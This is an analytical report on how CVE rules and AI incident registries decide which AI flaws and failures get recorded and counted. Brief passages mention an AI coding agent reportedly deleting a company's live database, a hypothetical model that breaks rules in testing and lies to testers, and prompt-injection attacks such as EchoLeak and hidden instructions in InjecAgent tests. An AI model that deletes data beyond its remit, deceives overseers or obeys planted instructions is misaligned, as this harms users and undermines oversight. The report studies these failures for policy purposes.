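A company that isn't a CNA has no right of first refusal. When the 2024 rules came in, the CVE Program (2024) explained that it would not contact such companies to offer it, which gives suppliers a good reason to join. The programme also said that each CNA decides what counts as "significant harm", one of the grounds on which a CNA should disclose a flaw.

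Rule 3.2.4.2, in the last row of the table, is new in version 4.2.0. A CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would interfere with assigning it and publishing the record. If it doesn't, it "effectively waives" its right of first refusal. For example, a supplier might take reports only through a bug bounty platform and forbid researchers to publish anything without its permission. Every CVE record needs at least one public source, so the supplier could block the record by withholding permission. Under the new rule, the researcher can ask another CNA instead.

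### Should a supplier judge its own product?

The main argument for letting suppliers go first is that they have the code, so they can usually tell which versions are affected and whether two bugs need separate repairs. An outsider may get these things wrong, which is partly why curl's developers became a CNA. A supplier can also publish the record together with the update.

But the supplier also has something to lose from a CVE record, which is a public admission that its product was unsafe and may lead to questions from customers who read it. That same supplier can decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability, how many identifiers it needs and when to publish them. Since April 2026, NIST no longer scores every record, so the supplier's severity score may also be the only one.

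MITRE, which describes itself as a neutral third party without commercial interests, can assign an identifier within a supplier's scope after a valid dispute. It says such disputes are common when a supplier has a "bug bar", a level of risk below which it doesn't assign identifiers. When a researcher wins a dispute, MITRE handles the case alongside its other pending requests without giving it priority, so a supplier that wrongly refuses to assign an identifier can still delay the record.

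Nobody can tell from public data how often suppliers wrongly refuse requests, because refusals leave no record. The curl and Copilot cases suggest that suppliers aren't always biased in their own favour, but curl and Microsoft are unusually open about their flaws, and a company that hides its flaws would be much harder to study.

Researchers who act as CNAs also have an interest in what gets a CVE ID. A security company gets publicity from the vulnerabilities it finds, so it has a reason to assign IDs to borderline cases. The right of first refusal partly protects suppliers from this incentive, and the Roots are supposed to protect researchers from the suppliers.

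### AI companies that number their own flaws

OpenAI was a CNA for its own products by November 2025, when it published its assignment policy. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, with a scope covering the software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. The site that published the article appears to use AI writers, so the date is less certain than one from the CVE Program would be. The article also treats the role as allowing Anthropic to assign CVE IDs to flaws that Claude finds in other companies' software, but the scope it gives doesn't cover those flaws. A separate temporary pilot does.

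Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI assigned the identifier for a flaw in its own product, the Atlas web browser. Atlas gave pages on OpenAI's sites access to some powerful functions. An attacker could use a hole in OpenAI's online forum to reach those functions, read a user's browsing history and open or close tabs. OpenAI told users which version to install and credited two outside researchers.

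The record names the browser as the affected product and mentions the forum only as a route of attack. This fits OpenAI's policy of generally not assigning numbers to flaws on its own servers, since users have to update the browser themselves but can't fix the forum.

Two other limits in the policy have received less attention than its exclusion of jailbreaks. It covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so it does not commit OpenAI to assigning CVE numbers to flaws its own staff find during routine testing, even if users need to install an update. It also excludes "misconfigurations". This exclusion is reasonable if a customer made the mistake, but the CVE rules recommend treating insecure default settings, which are the supplier's responsibility, as vulnerabilities.

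OpenAI also assigns identifiers only to "important" flaws in its own products. But it takes part in the CVE Program's pilot for flaws that AI models find in other people's software, where the program asks for an identifier for every publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets its criteria, whatever the severity. OpenAI may therefore have to assign an identifier to a minor flaw in a video player maintained by a volunteer, even though it would leave the same flaw out if it were in its own product, Atlas.

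A company that acts as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can have a broad scope and a narrow assignment policy. The scope gives it the first decision on a wide range of flaws, and the policy lets it leave many of them without identifiers. Suppose a researcher privately reports that a hosted chatbot leaks other users' conversations. The company agrees that this is a vulnerability, fixes its servers and pays a reward, but doesn't assign an identifier. The researcher can then ask a CNA of last resort for one, because both sides agree that the flaw was a vulnerability. The record would still need a public source, so the researcher or the company would have to publish an account of the leak.

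Rule 3.2.4.2 could help if the company's terms prevented this. OpenAI's policy probably wouldn't count as a waiver by itself. OpenAI asks researchers to keep quiet while it works on a fix and offers to agree on a publication date afterwards, and the CVE rules describe such a delay as a common part of disclosure. A permanent ban on publication would be a much clearer case of a waiver. Long delays fall between the two, and the rules set no maximum length.

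If the flaw is already public and the CNA has documented in advance that it won't assign an identifier, a Root can take the case without waiting 72 hours. But OpenAI's policy is only that it will "generally" not assign identifiers to flaws on its servers, so a Root might reasonably ask the company about the specific case first.

When AI is hosted, the supplier's knowledge is more valuable and harder to check, because only the supplier has the server logs, the weights and the earlier versions of the model. MITRE could review curl's decision because the code and the discussion were public. If a supplier has changed its chatbot since a flaw was reported, a Root might have only the researcher's screenshots and the supplier's explanation of why they don't show a vulnerability.

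### Who decides in the AI registries

None of the main AI incident registries lets a developer decide first whether to record an incident involving its products. Most have much simpler structures than CVE.

| Registry | Who decides on an entry | Who is above them |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Its editors | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit |
| AVID | Its maintainers | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit |
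| AIAAIC | The project that Charlie Pownall founded | Nobody outside the project |
| OECD monitor | Software that applies the OECD's definitions | The OECD and its member governments |

These arrangements let a few people make large decisions quickly. AVID's maintainers could pause new vulnerability entries by themselves. In the AIID, Daniel Atherton edits incidents and also helped write the guide that editors follow. The guide therefore draws on experience of editing incidents, but an outsider who thinks a rule is wrong has to persuade the people who wrote it.

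Funding is a weakness for the smaller projects. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, which summarises a March 2024 report by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, describes AI incident databases as relying on volunteers for data entry and on inconsistent funding from donations. That applies less to the OECD's monitor, since member governments fund the OECD and a foundation supported the monitor's creation. If one of the others lost funding, the effect might be less visible than CVE's crisis. Volunteers could add fewer incidents, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that fewer had occurred that year.

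The OECD is independent of AI companies, but it may have a different conflict of interest because its member governments also use AI. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, happened in a member country. Member governments don't choose the monitor's entries, but they have a say in the organisation that defines what counts as an incident.

The main outside check on all four is that none has a monopoly. If a developer persuaded AIID editors to remove an incident, the news stories would still exist and the OECD's software might already have recorded it. This helps protect against a registry that hides information, but someone wrongly accused by a registry might have to ask several of them for a correction.

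### One registry, a federation or several?

A single central registry would have one set of rules and one identifier for each case. CVE was close to this in its early years, when MITRE's analysts wrote most entries and could apply the same counting rules. This arrangement was easier to use but depended on MITRE's capacity. An organisation running a central registry of AI incidents would also need to understand hospital software, robotaxis, election deepfakes and welfare decisions well enough to judge what had caused the harm.

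In a federation, members divide the work and follow shared rules. CVE's experience suggests that this can greatly increase capacity, but that a central body still has to maintain the shared systems, hear appeals and deal with members that bundle records. Like CVE, a federation can also have hundreds of decision-makers but only one source of funding.

CSET proposes a federated system for reporting AI incidents in the United States, with three kinds of reports. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people and organisations could volunteer others, and members of the public would have an easy way to report harm. All reports would go to an external body and use a standard classification. A separate agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures, much as transport investigators do after a crash.

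Dixon and Frase base their mix of voluntary, compulsory and public reporting on experience in other industries. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Compulsory reporting can also miss incidents, because companies may not know about everyone they have harmed. Of the five jurisdictions' plans they examined, only China's addressed reports from the public. A person wrongly refused a benefit is often the first to notice, so letting the public report could catch cases that neither a company nor a newspaper would report.

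The proposal would produce more complete data than today's volunteer projects, but it needs legislation and lasting public funding. It was written when a US executive order on AI signalled interest in collecting incident data, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Compulsory reports may also contain trade secrets or medical details, so the public might see less of them than of an AIID record. Frase helped design one of the AIID's classification schemes, so she knows the problem from practice and may prefer a standard classification as the solution.

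A federation of incident registries also wouldn't have to copy CVE's right of first refusal. An AI developer may know best why its chatbot gave out an address, but the customer knows what happened afterwards. A sector regulator, such as the authority that licenses robotaxis, might be better placed than the system's developer to make the first decision on an incident.

The third option is to keep several independent registries and connect their entries. This already happens to some extent. Allmendinger and colleagues could match some entries from different collections because the entries shared an AIID number. Security teams also have to look beyond a single list. According to *Policy Pulse*, CISA told US agencies in August 2026 that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and that they should also fix flaws outside it.

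The designs would treat the online shop's chatbot leak differently if the body that considered it first decided not to record it:

| Design | Who decides first | If they refuse | If their funding stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central registry | The registry's staff | There is no record unless the registry allows an appeal | New entries stop |
| A federation | The member closest to the product or sector | A higher body can give the case to another member | Other members can continue if they don't rely on the same money or systems |
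| Independent registries | Each registry for itself | Another registry can still record it | The other registries continue, but some links may break |

Cross-references cost little compared with a new agency, but they only work if somebody maintains them. The AIID's redirects would keep another registry's links working after a merge. If the OECD's monitor split one event into two entries, both might point to one AIID incident, and a researcher would have to decide whether to count one event or two. Independent registries would also keep their different labels for near misses, and a researcher couldn't tell from a link between two entries which label to use.

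## How do registry rules shape which AI failures are counted and studied?

People who pool registry entries usually want a total and often want to know whether it is rising. A total can rise because AI systems are failing more often, because people are reporting a larger share of failures, or because a registry has changed its rules.

If a robotaxi company doubles its fleet, it will probably have more crashes. If a newspaper starts covering every minor crash, the AIID may gain records even if the number of crashes stays the same. If AIID editors gave each of the three blocked ambulances its own record, the count would rise from one to three without any new obstruction or article.

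A registry's choices can also make a total fall. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counted 13 AVID vulnerabilities for 2022, 27 for 2023 and none for later years. AVID has put its newer material into reports instead. A chart of the vulnerability counts alone would make it look as if AI vulnerabilities had stopped while chatbots were spreading.

Even a real rise in failures may reflect people using AI systems more, rather than the systems becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations for conversations in which US users ask a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated the number of these conversations from user figures and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated how many went badly from OpenAI's figures on how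 its models responded to difficult conversations of this kind.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | Up nearly tenfold |
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | Up sixfold |
| Estimated conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | Up threefold |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

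An estimated 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024, but the share of conversations that went badly fell sharply. The OECD entries, by contrast, suggest that the problem grew tenfold.

The estimates depend on bold assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rates to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may respond quite differently. When they calculated the uncertainty, they found a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell or stayed level, and a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining cases, they couldn't classify the trend. A rough estimate of use is still better than none, because readers can't tell from the raw counts whether a chatbot has become worse or just more popular.

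### Where the counts go wrong

Security researchers complained about misleading counts long before the AI registries existed. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) described four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics. Christey and Martin each maintained a large vulnerability list, and Christey had helped propose CVE. The table uses their terms to describe AI examples.

| Bias | What it affects | Example with AI |
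|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which products and sources people examine | The OECD's monitor reads the news, so it misses a researcher's technical note |
| Publication | Which findings people make public | A company repairs its chatbot and tells nobody |
| Abstraction | How many identifiers the same findings get | One prompt that works on twelve applications gets one identifier or twelve |
| Measurement | How people check and rate a finding | Microsoft scores EchoLeak at 9.3 and NIST scores it at 7.5 |

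Christey and Martin thought abstraction, or how a database groups vulnerabilities into entries, caused the most trouble, because analysts rarely realised that one database could count ten vulnerabilities as one while another counted them as ten.

One researcher's choice of what to study or publish can also change a trend in reported flaws. In August 2008, a single researcher with a simple search method caused a spike in reports of "symlink" flaws, in which a planted shortcut makes a program use the wrong file. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, started keeping new ones private to give his business an advantage. That would have lowered the number of published flaws without making the systems safer.

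A registry's choice of sources can also affect how harmful AI agents appear. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a collection of 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those 336 (24%) involved real harm. But one security blog, Embrace the Red, was the main source for 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that blog, the share would be 31%, and without the ten most common sources it would be 40%. A blogger who publishes more demonstrations of how to attack AI agents can therefore lower the share of recorded cases that involve real harm.

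Severity ratings can be too high or too low. Christey and Martin warned that raters often assume the worst when a report is vague, which inflates severity figures. In June 2026, by contrast, Citrix described CVE-2026-8452 as a memory error that could make its product behave erratically or stop working. In August, researchers at watchTowr Labs showed that a stranger could use it to run code. According to *Policy Pulse*, defenders who trusted Citrix's description gave the flaw too low a priority for about eight weeks.

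### Who gets into an incident registry

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions an incident has to meet before it appears in a public registry: the harm is detectable, somebody recognises AI's part in it, a record of it survives, the record reaches someone who will report it, the registry picks up the report, and the event fits the registry's scope.

An incident must pass every filter to reach the registry, so modest differences in pass rates compound. If 80% of incidents in one country pass each of six filters, about 26% reach the registry. If 60% pass each filter in another country, fewer than 5% do. The first country would seem to have more than five times as many incidents per head even if the true rates were the same.

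Which failures the AIID counts depends largely on what a small group of people read. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most submit incidents they happen to read about, though some run keyword searches or use translation software to cover foreign news. If a contributor started reading Portuguese-language news, the database could show an apparent rise in AI failures in Brazil.

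Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They warn researchers that an absence of records isn't evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents. A company can also have a high count for reasons unrelated to safety, such as selling many products, being tagged too freely by earlier editors, or having two versions of its name merged. A brand name can also hide changes, because the product sold under it in 2026 may have little in common with the 2022 version.

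They advise against reading incident counts as safety rates. Suppose one robotaxi company has 30 recorded crashes over 100 million miles, and another has 10 over 10 million miles. The first has three times as many crashes but less than a third of the crash rate. People can at least look up robotaxi mileage, but there is rarely an equivalent measure of use for hiring software or deepfake tools. Mengesha and colleagues had trouble even defining one for deliberate attacks, since attackers don't report how often they try and fail.

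### How many CVE records concern AI?

Counts of AI vulnerabilities have a more basic problem, because nobody has agreed on which vulnerabilities to include. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using several AI agents. The design was "actor-critic", which means that one part of the system proposes an answer and another criticises it. The agents put each record into one of three groups:

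- no connection with AI
- AI supply chain, for traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on
- adversarial AI, for attacks on the AI itself, which the system then matched to a list of attack types published by NIST

About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were in the supply-chain group, and about 670 were in the adversarial group. Most of the recorded problems with AI software were therefore ordinary software problems, much as in MITRE's list of AI-related weaknesses.

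When so few records belong to a group, small sorting errors can greatly distort its total. If the agents had wrongly labelled just 1% of the other 126,000 records as AI-related, those mistakes would account for about 1,260 of the 2,000. A system could therefore be 99% accurate overall and still produce a total that was mostly wrong. The total's reliability depends on how many of the records labelled as AI-related really concern AI, and how many AI records were missed. CVE descriptions are often too short to show whether a record concerns AI, which is probably why Maugeri recommends that later studies also use the full security advisories.

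Other counts use different definitions. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) looked for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and found only four from 2024, all prompt injections. The security company Expel instead counted any vulnerability in the products of 50 AI companies.

| Who counted | What they included | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and their implementations | Part of 2025 | 13 |
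| CIRCL | Records linked to CWE-1427, prompt injection | Up to November 2026 | 29 |
| Maugeri | Attacks on the AI itself | 2021 to 2025 | About 670 |
| Expel | Flaws in the products of 50 AI suppliers | All those it was tracking | More than 1,250 |
| Maugeri | Attacks on the AI and flaws in its supply chain | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Trend Micro | Any record it classed as AI-related | 2025 | 2,130 |

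Trend Micro's count for 2025 is more than 160 times Fluency Security's, although Fluency Security stopped counting before the end of the year. It is also larger than Maugeri's total for the whole period from 2021. Growth in AI software can't explain gaps that large, because all three counts include 2025.

Each of these definitions is reasonable. A company deciding whether to install an AI product should care about every flaw in it, including ordinary file-handling mistakes, but most of those flaws would be irrelevant to a researcher studying prompt injection. The totals become misleading when any of them is reported in a headline as "AI vulnerabilities" and a reader compares it with last year's figure from another source.

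### Does CVE's growth mean more danger?

CVE's overall total doesn't depend on how AI is defined, and it has grown very fast. In February 2026, FIRST forecast about 50,000 new records for the year. In April, Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, forecast 70,135, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. By September, the forecast had reached 96,000, about twice the 48,171 records of 2025.

Gamblin doesn't think this growth is a disaster. In "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", a talk at the CVE Program's July forum, he argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, and that the list is growing partly because detection has improved and there are more CNAs. A flaw that has been in a program since 2015 doesn't become more dangerous when it gets an identifier, and the identifier may help somebody fix it.

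Growth in the number of CNAs can't explain the whole increase, however. The number of CNAs grew by about a third between August 2024 and August 2026, while the annual number of records was on course to double in 2026 alone. Existing CNAs must be publishing more, or a few new ones must be publishing a great deal.

AI is clearly part of the reason. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, counted CVE records that credit a model or its operator with the discovery. From July 2025 to September 2026, the number of these records grew at a rate of 8.8 times a year, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 14.8. Some of that growth could come from people becoming more willing to disclose that they used AI, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

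The study also shows how to adjust for coverage. If a new CNA joined and reported only its worst flaws, the average severity of all CVE records would rise even though no product had become less safe. The study therefore held the issuing organisations fixed as they were in 2025, and the share of records rated high or critical still rose, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026.

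A change in who issues records is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though a change in what those organisations choose to publish still could. A sensible CNA with hundreds of reports waiting deals with the serious ones first, and the minor ones may wait months for an identifier. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security said at the forum that a discovery becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed and coordinated it. The number of records therefore depends partly on how many reviewers are available.

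Counting attacks measures danger better than counting named vulnerabilities, though it has gaps too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, about as many as before, even though many more records were published. However, the median time from a record's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days to 80.

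These figures support Gamblin's view that the total is a poor measure of risk. They don't prove that the extra flaws are harmless, because VulnCheck can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and attackers may not have exploited the newer flaws yet.

Vulnerabilities *in* AI are also easy to confuse with vulnerabilities *found by* AI. VulnCheck's 1% and Expel's 4.2% cover different groups of flaws, so one figure doesn't correct the other. VulnCheck's refers to flaws that AI discovered, in any kind of software. Expel's is the share of the flaws it was tracking in AI companies' products for which it found evidence of exploitation.

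### What happens when researchers pool the registries?

Combining incident registries should fill some of their gaps, because they cover different things. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIAAIC and the AIID on 5 May 2024, when AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AIID had 657. Both accept reports from anyone and review them before adding them, but AIAAIC includes an entry on a dispute over the material Adobe used to train its Firefly image generator, and AIID editors would normally leave such a dispute out.

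When a study pools several registries, the largest one's selection rules influence the findings most. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 7,027 of the 9,705 entries (72%) came from the OECD's monitor and 1,200 from the AIID, so a finding about "AI incidents" from that collection is mostly about news stories that the OECD's software selected. The researchers also represented each entry by a single article, usually the first one linked to it. That is a reasonable way to handle thousands of entries, but the study was about how people respond to incidents, and early articles seldom mention lawsuits, fines or recalls.

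Removing duplicates doesn't change the balance between sources much. In Allmendinger and colleagues' merged collection, 68% of the incidents still came from the OECD's monitor.

Overlap between lists can sometimes help to estimate what both have missed. Epidemiologists use a simple formula:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

If one registry has 1,000 incidents, another has 2,000, and 500 are in both, the estimated total is 4,000. Together the registries have 2,500 different incidents, so they would have missed about 1,500.

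The overlap between two registries can be used to estimate the total number of cases only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident registries draw on many of the same newspapers, so a famous robotaxi crash will probably be in all of them and a wrongly refused benefit in none. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. *The Agent Incident Registry* merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate entries but declines to infer from them how many events nobody disclosed, which seems right.

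### Failures that no registry reliably records

The next table shows how four registries would handle six kinds of failure if each applied its current rules in the usual way.

| Failure | AIID | OECD monitor | CVE | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crash | Yes | Yes, if the press covers it | No, unless an exploitable flaw caused it | Probably not, because it concentrates on general-purpose AI |
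| Data leak through an agent | Yes, if someone's data leaked; otherwise an issue | Yes, if the press covers it | Usually, if customers install the product | Yes |
| Jailbreak | An issue, unless harm follows | Perhaps a hazard | Usually not | Yes, with evidence |
| Deception seen only in testing | At most an issue | Perhaps a hazard | Usually not | Only if someone submits the test |
| Flaw silently fixed on a hosted service | No | No | No | No |
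| Small harm spread over millions | Often only an issue | Perhaps, if the press covers it | No | Perhaps, if a general-purpose model shows a measurable bias |

A robotaxi crash is the easiest failure to record because it has a date, a place, a damaged vehicle and often a police report. Leaks through agents are also fairly well covered, but the registries count different parts of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes EchoLeak but marks it as "demonstrated", because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, which the registry counts as real harm. Someone who ignored the "demonstrated" label would treat the two as the same kind of event.

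AVID includes jailbreaks, though mostly through volunteers. *The Agent Incident Registry* excludes jailbreaks that only produce text, unless a specific safety or security control failed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found few supplier programmes that accept jailbreak reports, so reporting to suppliers is seldom an alternative.

The other three kinds of failure have no reliable home.

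No registry in the table records a flaw that a company quietly fixes on its own servers, because each needs a public source or a contributor who saw the problem. CVE rule 4.2.5 also forbids a CNA to assign an identifier to a vulnerability it doesn't intend to disclose, unless someone else has disclosed it or is expected to. A company can still choose to disclose such flaws. SecurityWeek reported in November 2024 that Google Cloud would assign CVE identifiers to serious flaws in its services even when customers had nothing to install.

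Deception during testing is harder to fit into a registry. Suppose a model breaks one of its developer's rules during a test and then lies to the testers about it. The developer retrains the model, and the behaviour seems to disappear. The AIID presumes that failures confined to testing aren't incidents. A CVE entry would require a security impact, and rule 4.2.10 recommends against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so an unreleased model would normally be excluded anyway. AVID could record the behaviour, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model. The best evidence about a possible warning sign may therefore stay in the developer's files or in a long technical report that no registry has indexed.

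Small harms spread over many people go uncounted for a different reason. If a pricing algorithm wrongly charges two million people €3 each, it takes €6 million, but no customer has lost enough to hire a lawyer or interest a journalist. If a study estimated the total without identifying cases, the AIID would normally record it only as an issue. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English isn't the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody documents the pattern. For such diffuse harms, they recommend surveys and data from the companies, and an incident registry seems unlikely to do better.

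New reporting laws may not close these gaps for the public, and regulators could have much better data than researchers do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sends serious-incident reports to different authorities without requiring anyone to combine or publish them. California's law for the largest AI developers doesn't require public disclosure of incident reports either, nor does New York's, which takes effect in 2027.

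CISA acknowledges similar gaps in how ordinary security flaws are recorded. In June, CISA (2026) directed US agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. In guidance on the directive, quoted in *Policy Pulse*, CISA says that CVE is "not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities". It names two kinds that agencies should fix even without a CVE identifier: flaws in web applications, which often result from one site's unique setup, and exploitable settings in systems that verify users' identities.

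CISA defends these exclusions as a way to keep CVE usable. That is fair, because millions of websites have their own mistakes, and an identifier for each would help almost nobody. But many AI applications are unique setups too. If the online shop had built its own chatbot instead of buying one, the missing permission check might have existed only on that site. The customer's address would still have leaked, but the flaw probably wouldn't have qualified for a CVE identifier.

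### How the totals reach research and policy

Researchers tend to study failures for which data is easy to get. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka examined who takes responsibility after AI causes harm. They considered both the AIID and AIAAIC but used only the AIID because its data had the most suitable structure. They regarded the two registries' core data as similar, so the choice may not have changed the results much, but the study could not include disputes that appear only in AIAAIC.

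The fields in a registry's records also affect which questions researchers can study. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared the fields used for three AI incident databases and found plenty of information about where an incident happened and in which industry, but much less about its causes, its effects and what anyone did afterwards. This made it easy to count incidents in healthcare but hard to work out why they happened. Language models have since made this less of an obstacle. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* could study responses to incidents without relying on a registry's existing fields because it used a model to read and label the articles, although a model can't recover a cause that the article never mentions.

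Selection can also make a false pattern look convincing. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, only 8% of the cases involving AI assistants did real harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may well increase the danger, but this comparison can't show by how much. The records for less autonomous systems come mostly from researchers demonstrating attacks, which rarely hurt anyone, while those for fully autonomous systems include many more failures from ordinary use.

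The same registry can reveal gaps in tests even if its coverage is incomplete, because one real example is enough to show that a kind of failure is untested. Its team compared the records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. All the tests involve an attacker, but the registry has 92 cases in which an agent failed without one, as the Replit agent reportedly did. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would miss that whole kind of failure.

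Claims about trends need more care, which they don't always get. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026 among other sources, conclude that the monitoring of AI harm still relies on raw counts from news-based databases, without adjustment for how widely people use AI. Their references also include a 2025 policy paper by The Future Society titled *AI Incidents Are Rising*. The registries' totals are rising, but a policymaker can't tell from the title alone whether the cause is worse systems, wider use or more reporting, and each would call for a different response.

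Some researchers are more careful with their own counts, as the adjustment in *SoK* shows. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* doesn't correct its pooled data for media coverage, but it openly describes the result as a classification of "media-visible" responses. That is good enough for listing the ways people respond, though not for claiming that companies now apologise more often than they used to.

Governments also use registry entries to set deadlines for fixing flaws. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, identified by their CVE numbers. By 27 August 2026 it had 1,685 entries, less than half of one per cent of all CVE records. *Policy Pulse* calculated from the published dates that, of 11 entries added that week, six gave federal agencies three days to act and five gave them 14. A flaw in an AI product can trigger one of these deadlines only if it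 already has a CVE identifier. If the supplier regards the flaw as model behaviour, or fixes it on a server without telling anyone, the agency that was exposed may never be asked to check whether an attacker got in.
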